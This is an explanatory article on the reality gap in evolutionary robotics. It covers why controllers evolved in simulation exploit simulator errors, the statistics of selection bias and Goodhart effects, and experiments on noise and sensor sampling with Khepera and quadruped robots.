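# The reality gap in evolutionary robotics and methods for crossing it

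## What is the reality gap?

Evolutionary robotics designs robots by a procedure modelled on natural selection. An engineer decides how to score a robot's performance, and a computer then generates controllers, the programs that turn sensor readings into motor commands, and sometimes bodies as well. Over many generations, it keeps the better designs and varies them. Researchers have done most of this work in simulation, and when they transfer the best design to a physical robot, it often performs worse than it did in simulation or does something else entirely. This loss of performance or change of behaviour is the reality gap.

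Usage of the term varies a little. The International Society for Artificial Life's encyclopedia-style page *Evolutionary robotics* applies it to the unexpected differences between a simulated environment and the real one. It is better to measure how these differences affect the robot, because a simulator can be wrong about many things that no controller uses. For example, Jakobi (1997) writes in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* that there is little point in modelling the colour of objects for a robot whose only sensors are sonar.

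### Breeding a controller

An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of candidates, usually random, each represented by a code called its genotype. *Evolutionary robotics*, a review by Doncieux and colleagues (2015), breaks the scoring of a candidate into four steps: translate the genotype into a controller or a body, put the robot in its environment, let it act for a while, and compute the candidate's fitness, a number based on what the robot did. Fitter candidates are more likely to become parents. Recombination mixes the genotypes of two parents, mutation makes small random changes to the result, and the offspring form the next generation, which is scored in the same way. The loop stops when the best candidate is good enough or the budget of evaluations runs out.

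Meeden and Kumar (1998), in *Trends in Evolutionary Robotics*, explain the evolutionary operators by describing what each would do alone. Selection would fill the population with copies of the best member of the first generation, while mutation would wander at random through the possible designs. Together they move the population towards higher scores, and recombination makes the search less local. None of these steps involves checking how a candidate earned its score.

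A fitness function can be very short. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, in *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), quote one that Stefano Nolfi and others had used to evolve obstacle avoidance in a two-wheeled robot:

*F* = *V* (1 − √*D*) (1 − *I*)

Here *V* is the wheel speed summed over the trial, *D* is the difference between the speeds of the two wheels, and *I* is the strongest proximity sensor reading at each moment, also summed over the trial. All three are normalised. A robot that stands still scores zero because *V* is zero. One that drives in tight circles scores lower because *D* is high, and one that stays close to the walls scores lower because *I* is high. The formula doesn't specify how to get round an obstacle, so the search has to find a way.

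The controller is usually a small artificial neural network, a set of simple units joined by weighted connections. Sensor readings set the activity of the input units. Each later unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, and passes on a value that depends on the sum. The activity of the last units sets the motors. Signals in a feedforward network run one way, while a recurrent network has some connections that loop back, which gives the controller a short memory. Meeden and Kumar describe a network that steers a robot to a charging area when its battery runs low. It has twelve inputs, five recurrent hidden units and two outputs, with about a hundred weights in total. The genotype for such a network can be little more than a list of these weights.

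Doncieux and colleagues favour networks because they constrain the search very little. A network can turn raw sensor readings into low-level motor commands without a designer specifying the steps in between. Sofge, Potter and colleagues (2007), in *Challenges and Opportunities of Evolutionary Robotics*, add that small changes to a network produce small changes in its behaviour. A mutated offspring therefore usually behaves slightly differently from its parent and only sometimes fails to work, which is necessary for gradual selection.

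Much of the early work used a single type of robot, the Khepera, developed at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. The standard reference is *Mobile robot miniaturisation* (Mondada, Franzi and Ienne, 1994). The Khepera is a cylinder less than 6 cm across and 3 cm high, weighs about 70 grams, and drives on two motorised wheels. Eight infrared sensors, six at the front and two at the back, emit light and measure how much returns from nearby objects. They can also measure ambient light. The robot's whole environment can fit on a desk, with cables running to a computer and a power supply. Its wheels are very precise, and Jakobi and colleagues warn that it is probably far easier to simulate accurately than many other robots. Success in transferring a controller from simulation to a Khepera is therefore weak evidence about what would happen with, say, a walking machine.

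### Why researchers simulate at all

Scoring every candidate on the real robot would avoid the gap, but it is slow because a robot works in real time and evolution needs many evaluations. Jakobi writes that a typical run involves hundreds of thousands. At twenty seconds a trial, the length that Jakobi and colleagues used in 1995, a hundred thousand trials would take one robot 23 days of continuous running. Evolving simple obstacle avoidance on a physical Khepera took 65 hours for only a hundred generations, and Jakobi expected that more interesting behaviours might need thousands or even millions of generations.

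Simulation greatly shortens these times. One of the 1995 runs consisted of a thousand evaluations, each with two twenty-second trials. That is about eleven hours of driving, which a workstation of the period simulated in roughly forty minutes.

Evolving controllers on a physical robot is slow and has other practical problems. A person or device has to return the robot to a starting position between trials and record what it did. Batteries run down, and a power cable is not always practical. The controllers in the first generations are more or less random, so they drive the robot into things and can break it. Sofge and colleagues also mention the risk to bystanders. These problems pushed most researchers towards simulation, including several who distrusted it.

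### The early warnings

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, was among those who distrusted simulation. In his 1992 paper *Artificial Life and Real Robots*, one of the first on evolving robot controllers, he expected that much of the work would have to be done in simulation. But he also thought it "a near certainty" that programs that worked well on simulated robots would completely fail on real ones. He argued that real-world dynamics are very hard to simulate, and that real sensors give at best a fuzzy approximation of what they supposedly measure, and often something quite different. Jakobi and colleagues, who quote him, suspect that he was thinking of devices less well behaved than the Khepera robot.

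Tim Smithers made a different complaint in 1994, that researchers were using the word "simulation" for abstract models of imaginary robot-like entities rather than models of particular machines. Meeden and Kumar describe the extreme case, simulated "robots" whose sensors deliver information about whole objects, which no existing hardware could supply. The question of transfer (running on a physical robot what evolved in simulation) hardly arises for these agents, since there is no robot to transfer to.

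Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey, at the University of Sussex, shared these worries. In a 1992 paper, summarised by Jakobi and colleagues, they called for regularly validated simulators built on large amounts of measured data, with suitable noise at all levels. They also wanted controllers made of noise-tolerant units, which might compensate for some of the remaining discrepancies, and suggested adding more noise than the robot itself shows, to blur the simulator's errors.

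In *Issues in Evolutionary Robotics*, Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1992) describe a procedure in which the experimenter regularly tests evolved controllers on the real robot and corrects any serious discrepancy between its behaviour and the simulation. The models of the sensors and motors are based on careful measurements, and the simulated environments vary so that no controller can specialise in one of them. They point out that "it is not our world that is being simulated, but the robot's". For a Khepera robot, that world consists of eight sensor readings at a time, which makes simulating it seem manageable.

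They also proposed treating the remaining errors as noise, which an adaptive network could adjust to as long as the errors were not too big. This is open to doubt because noise varies from one trial to the next, while a simulator's errors are usually the same every time, so a controller can come to depend on them.

Harvey and colleagues had "strong doubts" about simulation in the long run, mainly because simulating even a medium-resolution visual system was very slow on the computers of 1992. Mataric and Cliff (1996), in *Challenges in Evolving Controllers for Physical Robots*, turned this sort of worry into a general argument. According to Jakobi, they argued that if only a carefully constructed and empirically validated simulator can guarantee transfer, more complicated robots and behaviours will need more complicated simulators. Eventually such a simulator will take so much computing that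 it loses its speed advantage over the real robot, and building it will take longer than fast evolution saves. Working on real robots had problems too. Watson and colleagues (2002), summarising the same paper, note that Mataric and Cliff also counted evaluation time and the robustness of hardware among the field's key problems.

Faster computers have since reduced the computing time, but they have reduced the design work less. The argument's weakest point is its first assumption, that only a faithful simulator will work. Later researchers have tried adding noise, building minimal simulations that model only what the task needs, selecting for controllers likely to transfer, correcting simulators with measurements, evolving on the hardware itself, fabricating evolved bodies, and storing repertoires of behaviours that a robot can try out.

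The results available by the mid-1990s were mixed, which made Brooks's "near certainty" look too strong. In the survey that opens their 1995 paper, Jakobi and colleagues report that controllers evolved on a very crude model of a Lego robot behaved significantly differently on the real one. Controllers evolved in the manufacturer's simulator of the Nomad 200, a sonar-equipped robot, behaved very similarly in reality and were only slightly less successful. Meeden and Kumar mention networks for a vehicle that were trained in simulation and always did better in the real world. Opinion still remained divided. They also quote Brady and Hu, who wrote in 1997 that simulation in robotics had "mostly been a complete waste of time".

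### What counts as crossing the gap

Some of this disagreement comes from the fact that researchers did not mean the same thing by success. Jakobi (1997) distinguishes three tests.

Miglino, Lund and Nolfi (1995) compared a controller's fitness in simulation with its fitness on the real robot. An experimenter can track the difference between the two scores, provided that the robot's fitness can be measured in the real arena. The comparison can also mislead, because two quite different behaviours may earn the same score.

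Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey looked for similar behaviour instead. They watched the simulated and the real Khepera and marked the correspondence between them out of ten, with a separate mark for the quality of the behaviour in simulation. They conceded that the marks were subjective, and found that correspondence came in degrees. A mediocre controller can transfer perfectly by this measure. One of their light-seeking controllers scored ten for correspondence because its behaviour on the robot was observably identical to its behaviour in simulation, but it scored only five for quality.

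By 1997 Jakobi had moved to a third test, under which a controller has crossed the gap if thorough testing shows that, on the real robot, it reliably does the task it evolved to do. This test doesn't compare the real robot with the simulated one, so a robot that reaches the lamp more slowly than in simulation, and by a quite different route, would pass it but do badly on the other two.

Jakobi's later test is the natural choice for an engineer who wants a working robot. However, it cannot detect a drop from excellent to adequate performance, and someone still has to decide how reliable a controller must be. The test is also not neutral between methods. Jakobi adopted it partly because his proposed stripped-down simulations do not always allow a comparison of fitness or behaviour. A success rate from one study and a fitness loss from another may therefore measure different things, even when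 both papers use the phrase "crossing the reality gap".

### Inaccurate simulators and exploited ones

A controller can fail on the robot for two easily confused reasons. The first is that the simulator is inaccurate. For example, the simulated wheels may respond a little faster than the real ones. Evolved and hand-written controllers both face this kind of error, and the harm it does depends on how much error the task tolerates. Jakobi compares the easy cases to firing a shotgun at a barn door from five paces, where a shot aimed a metre off still hits. Controllers that constantly correct their movements tolerate more error than those that commit to a movement in advance. An inaccuracy of this kind can even help the robot, as it may have done for the vehicle that performed better in reality.

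The other reason is that evolution selected the controller because of the simulator's inaccuracy. Jakobi and colleagues found a clear case in 1995. They had evolved obstacle avoidance in a simulator without noise, where the robot always reacts in the same way to the same situation. One controller always turned exactly ninety degrees, which in simulation carried the robot round the room indefinitely and earned a good score. The network was in effect blind on one side, but this did no harm as long as the robot stayed on its circuit. The real Khepera robot never responds in exactly the same way twice, so its turns were never exactly ninety degrees. It could not settle into the circuit and ended up hitting objects.

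That simulator made only a small error by leaving out a little jitter in the sensors and wheels. A controller that sensed both sides and corrected its course would have performed almost as well with the jitter included, but this one scored well only because the jitter was missing. A behaviour that scores well only because it relies on something the simulator gets wrong is a simulator exploit. Doncieux and colleagues refer to this danger when they call evolutionary algorithms opportunistic and ask researchers to discuss whether a simplified model is adequate before drawing conclusions about a real robot.

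An ordinary simulator inaccuracy can raise or lower a controller's simulated score, but the effect is modest if the simulator is right on average. An exploit, in which a controller benefits from a simulator error, always raises the score, since selection would not otherwise have favoured it. It can also depend on a detail so minor that a general check of the simulator's accuracy would miss it.

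## Why does evolution find a simulator's errors?

Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) point out in *Crossing the Reality Gap* that engineers mostly know where their simulation tools are unreliable and avoid relying on those parts. Nothing makes an optimisation algorithm avoid them. This explains why evolution doesn't avoid a simulator's errors, but the solutions it selects also regularly depend on those errors, and the reason for that is mostly arithmetic.

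### Selecting favourable error

A candidate's score in a simulator is a sum of two parts:

simulated fitness = true fitness + model error

A candidate's score in simulation is its true fitness, meaning the score it would earn on the real robot, plus the simulator's error, which can be positive or negative. A candidate can rank first because it is good, because the simulator overrates it, or for both reasons. An algorithm that picks the highest simulated score therefore tends to pick a large positive error as well as high true fitness.

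Suppose a simulator scores 1,000 candidates, and each score is the candidate's true fitness plus a model error. True fitness and error are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the simulator is not biased for or against any candidate. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 normal draws lies on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score is on average about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. True fitness and error each contribute half of the variance in the scores, so on average each contributes half of the winner's score, about 2.3.

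With a worse simulator, whose errors have a standard deviation of 3, the winner scores about 10.2. True fitness now supplies only a tenth of the variance, so the winner's true fitness is about 1.0. The truly best of the 1,000 candidates has a fitness of about 3.2, and the algorithm has most likely passed it over. The same calculation for a larger search gives the last two rows of this table:

| Candidates | Standard deviation of error | Winner's simulated fitness | Winner's true fitness |
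| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 10.2 | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| 100,000 | 3 | 13.9 | 1.4 |

With the worse simulator, a hundred times as much search adds about 3.6 to the winner's simulated fitness but less than 0.4 to its true fitness.

Decision analysts know this effect from *The Optimizer's Curse* by Smith and Winkler (2006), who showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. The effect occurs even in small populations. For options of equal true value, *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* puts the expected disappointment at about 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three options and about 2 with thirty. Picking the top scorer may still be the right decision, as *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, also points out.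 In every row of the table, the winner is better than an average candidate, whose true fitness is 0, but it should not be expected to be as good as its score.

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version of this for robot simulators. They work in reinforcement learning, where a controller (there called a policy) improves by trial and error instead of breeding, but the proof doesn't depend on how the optimiser works. Suppose nobody knows the robot's exact masses, friction coefficients and delays. The trainer draws *n* plausible sets of values, runs a simulator with each, and keeps the controller θ with the highest average score *Ĵₙ*(θ). Let *J*(θ) be the average over all plausible values. Then the simulation optimisation bias, as they call it, is never negative:

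E[max *Ĵₙ*(θ)] − max *J*(θ) ≥ 0

The overestimate follows from Jensen's inequality. On any given draw of simulators, the chosen controller scores at least as well as the truly best controller, whose score equals its true performance on average. So the chosen controller's average score is at least as high as the best true performance any controller could achieve, while its own true performance may be lower. Drawing more simulators never increases the expected overestimate and can reduce it.

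The proof assumes that the simulator has uncertain parameters and is right on average, so it doesn't cover a simulator that models slipping feet badly at every parameter setting.

### Why evolution can do worse than the arithmetic

The worked example makes simulation look better than it does in most real cases, partly because it doesn't specify the kind of error. Suppose the error, with standard deviation 3, were pure noise, drawn afresh on every trial. Averaging nine trials per candidate would cut its standard deviation to 1 and raise the winner's true fitness from 1.0 to 2.3. If the error is systematic, it is the same every time a given candidate is tested, so the winner's true fitness stays at 1.0 however many trials are averaged. Adding noise to the simulator does change which behaviours score well, but too much noise creates new exploits.

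Systematic error is also heritable. A controller that scores well because of a lucky starting position doesn't pass that luck on to its offspring, but one that scores well because the simulator models contact between foot and floor badly passes on the movement that produces the contact. Mutation then produces some offspring that gain slightly more from the error, and selection keeps them. The worked example draws its 1,000 candidates only once, whereas evolution keeps moving the population towards higher scores, including in regions where scores rise only because the error grows.

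*Embedded Agency* (2019) uses "regressional Goodhart" for cases where a proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, as in the table, and "extremal Goodhart" for cases where optimisation pushes candidates out of the range in which the correlation held. Both are named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The second is harder to anticipate, because a check on ordinary candidates won't reveal it. A simulator validated on typical, rather clumsy controllers may be accurate for those but badly wrong for the extreme ones that evolution eventually produces.

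Assuming normal distributions is also mild, because it makes very large errors very rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum of a goal and a discrepancy, and finds that normally distributed discrepancies do only weak damage. If the discrepancy instead follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation between score and goal becomes negative among the top scores, so raising the score further makes the true result worse. Software bugs are plausibly closer to this case, because a simulator may score nearly all controllers tolerably well but give a handful absurd scores. It is also doubtful that the goal and the discrepancy are independent. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops that assumption. It treats correlation as only a first check and recommends tracking the expected value of the goal itself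 as the score rises, which for a robot means testing it.

### A quadruped with two parameters

Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux ran such tests on a walking robot and reported them in *The Transferability Approach* (2013). Their shorter paper, *Crossing the Reality Gap*, adds a map of the whole search space. The robot was built from a Bioloid construction kit and had four legs, with two motors on each. They simulated it with the Bullet physics engine and tracked the real robot with motion capture. Fitness was the distance covered in ten seconds.

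The controller was about as simple as a walking controller can be. Each motor followed a sine wave with a period of one second, and two numbers between 0 and 1, *p*₁ and *p*₂, determined all eight waves:

angle = (5π/12) · *d* · *p*₁ − (5π/12) · *p*₂ · sin(2π*t* − φ)

Here *d* is 1 for the front-right and rear-left legs and −1 for the other two, and φ puts the lower motor of each leg a quarter of a cycle behind the upper one. *p*₁ sets the posture around which the legs swing, and *p*₂ sets how far they swing. Evolution could adjust only these two numbers, so it had little scope to exploit the simulator's errors in the intricate ways one might expect of a large neural network.

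The gap still appeared in ten runs reported by Mouret and colleagues, where the best controllers covered an average of 1,294 mm in simulation but 411 mm on the robot. The standard deviation was 55 mm in simulation and 425 mm on the robot, where it exceeded the average distance. That spread would be consistent with a few controllers walking about a metre and most barely moving, in which case the 411 mm average describes none of them well. The simulated scores were also too close together to help much in telling good controllers from bad ones.

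This pattern is known in statistical modelling as overfitting, and a standard remedy is to stop training early. The map of the search space gives reason to doubt that early stopping would have worked here.

With only two parameters, the search space is a square, and Mouret and colleagues covered it with 5,500 trials in simulation and 5,500 on the real robot, interpolating between them. At ten seconds each, the robot trials add up to more than fifteen hours of walking. The simulated fitness landscape has four main peaks, while the real one seems to have a single important peak, and their zones of high fitness overlap only in one small area. Controllers in the top left corner of the square do very well in simulation and very badly on the robot. A run that heads for that corner is probably climbing the wrong hill from early on, so its earlier candidates are just lower on the same hill. Early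 stopping helps when a search finds controllers that work on the robot and then makes them worse, so it probably wouldn't help such a run.

The map also corrects a tempting reading of the averages, that the simulator was too optimistic about what the robot could do. The best controllers covered about 1,500 mm in both landscapes. Small as the zone of overlap was, it held many controllers that exceeded 900 mm both in simulation and in reality, comparable to gaits tuned by hand, and there the simulated and real movements looked alike. The simulator had the robot's top speed about right and was wrong about which controllers would reach it. Good, transferable gaits were available all along, and selection on simulated distance had no means of preferring them. (The same researchers' remedy was to give it one.)

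Mouret and colleagues trace the errors mainly to the feet. The simulator's contact model was not accurate enough to reproduce slipping, so any gait that relied on complicated contacts with the floor behaved differently on the robot. Gaits that keep the robot off balance for much of the time are harder to simulate than steady ones, because small inaccuracies grow quickly in an unstable system. In their experience, the best solutions in simulation are often highly dynamic and depend strongly on unrealistic effects. If so, fitness and error were linked here, because rewarding distance pushed the search towards fast, unstable gaits, where the simulator was least reliable.

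A different physics engine would probably still have produced false peaks, though perhaps in different places. *20 Years of Reality Gap* (Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis, 2017) looks back on work with three engines, ODE, Bullet and Dart. None of them notably improved accuracy, and all led to reality gap problems.

### Exploding robots and other anecdotes

The quadruped's exploits were subtle because its simulated gaits could pass for walking, but other exploits are blatant. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis say that simulated robots commonly "explode" in evolutionary robotics. A physics engine holds a simulated robot together by enforcing constraints at its joints. Some evolved movements break those constraints, so the robot flies apart and its main body shoots off at high speed. If fitness is distance or speed, the exploding robot gets the highest score.

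*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* by Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2020) is the largest collection of such stories. In several of them, the researchers worked out how evolution had exploited the simulator. In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved the bodies and controllers of virtual creatures made of blocks. His simulator calculated motion with Euler's method, which advances in short steps and treats the rate of change as constant within each one. This worked for ordinary movement, but errors accumulated when something moved fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, gaining enough free energy from the errors to move through the water at high speed. Others knocked two of their own corners together in a way that triggered a fault in the collision code and threw them into the air.

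Nick Cheney's soft robots show how evolution can make a simulator less accurate. His simulator saved computing time by using longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells, on the assumption that they were more stable. Evolution reduced the bodies to a few cells. The steps became so long that the lowest cells sank into the ground before the software detected a collision, and the force that pushed them out again made the creatures vibrate and drift quickly. The size of the error depended on the body's design, so selection could increase it.

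In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved control software for the cables that bring aircraft to a stop when they land on a carrier. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, which made him suspicious. They produced forces so large that the value overflowed, and the simulator sometimes recorded a force of zero, which counted as a very gentle landing.

Fixing the simulator had mixed results in these cases. After Sims fixed his, creatures evolved that moved in many interesting ways without breaking the laws of physics. William Punch was working with physicists on low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms when his algorithm put all the atoms on the same point. The physicists patched their energy model to forbid this, but the next run violated a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. A patch removes one error that raised scores, and the search then moves to the next highest-scoring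 solution, which may exploit another error.

Some of the best-known stories in the collection concern faults in the reward rather than in the simulator. Sims also rewarded creatures for their average speed over the ground, and got tall, rigid ones that fell over. The simulator modelled the fall correctly, and a real body of that shape would fall too, so this behaviour might well transfer. Lehman and colleagues classify such cases as misspecified fitness functions, and most of the simulator exploits as "unintended debugging".

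The collection's first-hand, fact-checked accounts show that exploits happen in many laboratories and many kinds of simulator, and the best accounts show exactly how. They can't show how often exploits happen, because the organisers appealed for stories on mailing lists, received 90 and printed 32 as a "greatest hits" selection, with no count of the runs in which nothing odd occurred. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers as a next step. They also note that papers usually report the final, successful experiment and leave out the bugs exposed by earlier ones, so the ordinary literature makes exploits look rarer than they are. Most of the simulated creatures had no physical counterpart, so the quadruped's 1,294 and 411 mm are better evidence of how much exploits hurt performance on a real machine.

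Simulator errors that hinder candidates tend to be easier to notice than errors that help them. In 1996 David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving controllers for a simulated robot arm when runs began to take five times as long as before. A bug had disabled the arm's main motor, but the evolved controllers still reached their targets by whipping the elbow round so that inertia turned the whole robot. The researchers found the bug because progress was slow. A bug that helps candidates tends to speed progress up, and an experimenter has less reason to investigate a run that is going well.

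Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to watch their simulated solutions regularly. This will catch an exploding robot or a body that drifts by vibrating. It would have helped much less with the quadruped, where the problem was whether a foot gripped or slipped.

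## Does realistic noise make evolved controllers transfer?

The obvious remedy for a simulator with too little noise is to measure the noise in the robot's sensors and motors and add it to the simulation. Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey recommended this in 1992, along with extra noise to blur the simulator's errors. Three years later, they and Nick Jakobi tested both ideas on a Khepera robot in the experiment that produced the ninety-degree turner.

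### Fitting the simulator to the robot

After some initial experiments, Jakobi and colleagues decided by intuition what to model. For example, they included the distance from an infrared sensor to the nearest object but left out the height of objects. They then wrote equations from elementary physics, leaving some constants blank. To set these constants, they put the robot in known situations, recorded the sensor values and their spread, and chose the constants that best fitted the recordings.

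Their infrared model gives an idea of the level of detail. Ten rays fan out over 180 degrees from each simulated sensor, and the reading is

*I* = Σ cos βᵢ · (*a*/*dᵢ*² + *b*)

Here *dᵢ* is the distance along ray *i* to an object, βᵢ is the angle at which the ray leaves the sensor, and the fitted constants are *a* = 3515.0 and *b* = −91.4. Readings rise steeply as an object gets closer, and an object straight in front of the sensor adds more to the reading than one off to the side.

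Ambient light took more work to model. They treated a 60-watt desk lamp as five point sources, with the middle one brightest, and traced the light that reached a sensor directly and the light that bounced off a wall first. For the wheels, they imitated the feedback controller that keeps each of the Khepera's wheels close to its commanded speed. The three settings that best reproduced the measured movement were the ones the robot's own controller uses, which supports the model.

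The simulator also had known gaps. It advanced in steps of a tenth of a second, which is coarse for a robot that has to turn as soon as it senses an obstacle. It used the same equation for all eight infrared sensors, although real sensors differ from one another. It drew noise from a bell curve with the measured standard deviation and didn't model each sensor's noise in any finer detail.

### Thirty runs at three noise levels

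The experiment had two tasks. In obstacle avoidance, the robot had to cover as much ground as possible in a square arena with 50 cm sides and four cardboard cylinders inside. In light seeking, it had to reach the lamp from the far end of a larger arena.

For obstacle avoidance, Jakobi and colleagues changed the fitness function that Nolfi and others had used. They dropped the penalty for being close to objects, because a robot in such a cluttered arena can't go fast and straight without avoiding them. They also let left and right turns cancel, so a robot lost points for always turning the same way. For light seeking, fitness was 1 divided by the sum of the robot's squared distances to the lamp over all time steps.

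They ran each task five times with no noise, five times with the observed noise, and five times with double the observed standard deviation, for thirty runs in total. They then tested the evolved controllers on the real Khepera and scored each one out of ten for how well it performed in simulation and for how closely its behaviour on the robot matched its behaviour in simulation.

| Task | Noise in simulator | Mean quality | Mean correspondence | Lowest and highest correspondence |
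| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obstacle avoidance | None | 4.0 | 6.2 | 4, 8 |
| Obstacle avoidance | Observed | 6.0 | 8.0 | 7, 9 |
| Obstacle avoidance | Double | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5, 8 |
| Light seeking | None | 6.4 | 5.6 | 4, 8 |
| Light seeking | Observed | 6.8 | 7.8 | 6, 10 |
| Light seeking | Double | 5.8 | 5.4 | 2, 7 |

Observed noise gave the best averages on both tasks and both marks. With five runs per row, the marks overlap considerably, and a rank test comparing observed noise with none is not significant at the usual 5% level on either task alone. When the two tasks are pooled, mean correspondence is 7.9 with observed noise, 5.9 with none and 6.1 with double, and chance would produce a lead as large as either of these only about one time in fifty. That calculation assumes the marks are unbiased, but the experimenters marked their own controllers, and their paper mentions no attempt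 to hide from them which noise level a controller came from.

The comments beside the marks are more convincing than the averages because they fit what one would predict. Controllers evolved without noise mostly behaved more noisily on the robot than in simulation, and most of those evolved with double noise behaved less noisily or responded less. But six of the ten controllers evolved with observed noise were also "a little noisier" on the robot, so the simulated noise may have been slightly too weak or of the wrong kind.

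Quality also peaked at the observed noise level, which Jakobi and colleagues regard as probably a coincidence. They scored each candidate on only two trials. Without noise, a brittle strategy that works from some starting positions and fails from others can get a very high score by luck. With double noise, the same controller can get quite different scores on two identical evaluations, so selection is less reliable. Unlike the best noise level for correspondence, which depends on the robot, the best level for quality therefore depends on how many trials go into a score.

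The change to the fitness function had less effect than intended. Only two of the fifteen obstacle-avoidance runs produced a controller that turned both ways to avoid obstacles. The controllers from the other runs followed walls, went in loops or always turned the same way.

These results came from a robot that is unusually easy to simulate. Even so, Jakobi and colleagues had difficulty simulating how the infrared and ambient-light modes of its sensors interfere with each other, and they expected their approach to become less feasible rather quickly as interactions got more complex. But in their survey they also reported that Adrian Thompson had evolved hardware controllers for a much more cumbersome robot, using a rather crude sonar simulation with added noise, and had transferred them with significant success.

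### Exploiting too little noise and too much

The ninety-degree turner depended on noise being absent. Its path formed a closed loop only if every turn was identical, because an error in one turn changes the angle at which the robot meets the next wall. Although it scored well on the fitness function, the markers gave it only 4 for quality and 5 for correspondence.

The other, less intuitive exploit appeared in one of the light-seekers evolved with double noise. It used two sensors, one on each side, and each drove the opposite wheel, so light on the left sped up the right wheel and turned the robot left, towards the lamp. The network's inputs were divided into bands, and a reading in the lowest band gave no positive input. When the robot faced the lamp directly, both sensors were only just lit, and both readings fell in the lowest band.

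In a low-noise environment, the two sensors never gave positive input at the same time, so the robot turned slightly from side to side without advancing. In the simulator, the doubled noise occasionally lifted both readings out of the lowest band at once, so both wheels turned and the robot moved forward. This behaviour scored 7 for quality. The real robot jittered rapidly from side to side, approached the lamp very slowly and occasionally backed away into the rear wall. The controller scored 2 for correspondence, the lowest of the thirty.

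Doubling the noise can make both sensors' readings leave the lowest band together about fifty times as often. Suppose a reading has to rise by two standard deviations of the real noise to leave that band, and the two sensors fluctuate independently. With real noise, each reading rises that far about 2.3% of the time, and both do so together about 0.05% of the time. With doubled noise, the same rise is only one standard deviation, so each reading reaches it 16% of the time and both together 2.5% of the time.

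Adding noise doesn't by itself make a controller robust. If the noise is present in every trial, a controller can rely on it just as it can rely on the position of a wall. Jakobi argued in 1997 that the controllers in the double-noise runs had met the same unrealistically noisy world every time, so they had not been selected to cope with different ones. He concluded that the noise level should change between trials.

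Jakobi and colleagues call their support for the idea of blurring the simulator's errors with noise "inconclusive". Controllers evolved with observed noise transferred well even though the simulator ignored the differences between individual sensors, so the noise may have compensated for that error. But they did no run that modelled those differences, so how much the noise contributed is unknown. The 1992 proposal was to use more noise than the robot shows, and on both tasks correspondence was worse with this extra noise than with observed noise.

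Meeden and Kumar suggest that doubling the observed noise is too drastic and that a smaller increase might help. They were trying to reconcile the result with that of the vehicle whose controllers did better in reality than in simulation. The suspected cause in that case was that the simulator was noisy all the time and the real vehicle only occasionally. The 1995 experiment included no noise level between the observed one and its double, so it can't show whether a smaller increase would help. Carvalho and Nolfi (2022) write that the field still lacks methods for choosing suitable ranges of variation, including sensor noise, and propose one.

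A few years after the Khepera experiment, a very noisy simulator did much better. In *Noise and the Pursuit of Complexity*, Anil Seth (1998) evolved controllers for a Khepera with an imaginary battery, which it could recharge by driving over a black patch in a lamp-lit corner of its arena. Fitness increased with speed and distance from the walls, so recharging helped only by giving the robot more time to score. Dario Floreano and Francesco Mondada had evolved this behaviour on a physical robot in ten days.

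Seth ran the evolution with a lot of noise and with almost none. Both versions produced equally fit controllers in simulation, though the noisy one did so faster. On the real robot, the controllers from the noisy simulator worked without adjustment and very rarely bumped into a wall. Those from the low-noise simulator did not transfer well.

He then studied six controllers of each kind in simulation. When he removed the black patch, the controllers evolved with noise still steered to the right corner and searched around it. When he removed the lamp, they drove normally for a while and then began to circle. The controllers evolved in the quiet simulator did not respond to either change. They drove in straight lines and turned at walls, which brings a robot back to the charger from time to time as long as the arena is perfectly predictable.

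This was another exploit, and the simulated scores did not reveal it. Seth suggests that high noise made the simple strategy unworkable, so evolution could reach the better one directly.

Seth's experiment doesn't show that very high noise is safe, because it can't separate the effect of noise within a trial from the effect of variation between trials. His noisy condition followed Jakobi's later advice and also changed the size of the arena, the size of the charging area and the noise levels from one trial to the next. His quiet condition had none of this. The double-noise light-seeker gives some reason to think that much of the effect came from the variation between trials.

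### Sampling the sensors instead

Researchers can also store real measurements in a table rather than fit equations to them. They place the robot at many known distances and angles from an object and record what its sensors return. The simulator then looks up the entry for the robot's current position instead of calculating a value.

*How to Evolve Autonomous Robots* (Nolfi, Floreano and colleagues, 1994) described a Khepera simulator of this kind. According to Jakobi and colleagues, obstacle avoidance evolved in it transferred poorly. They suspected that the sampling was too coarse and included too few readings at each point to establish how much they varied.

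Miglino, Lund and Nolfi (1995), in *Evolving mobile robots in simulated and real environments*, had more success with the same approach. They evolved the connections of a very simple network without hidden units. According to the survey *Evolutionary Robotics* by Meyer, Husbands and Harvey, the fitness function rewarded speed, straight movement and obstacle avoidance. Miglino and his colleagues built what they considered an accurate model by sampling the world through the robot's own sensors and motors. Adding what they call "conservative" noise significantly reduced the remaining performance loss on the real robot.

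Sampling each sensor separately captures its quirks, even those nobody has noticed, whereas the fitted equations of 1995 treated all the sensors as identical. But sampling takes a lot of measuring, leaves gaps between the sampled points, and requires new readings for each new kind of object. An equation covers the points in between and carries over more easily to a new arena, although it takes more computing.

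Jakobi and colleagues thought their results justified using equations. I put less weight on that conclusion than they did, if only because their noise-free runs used the same equations and averaged 5.9 for correspondence.

 

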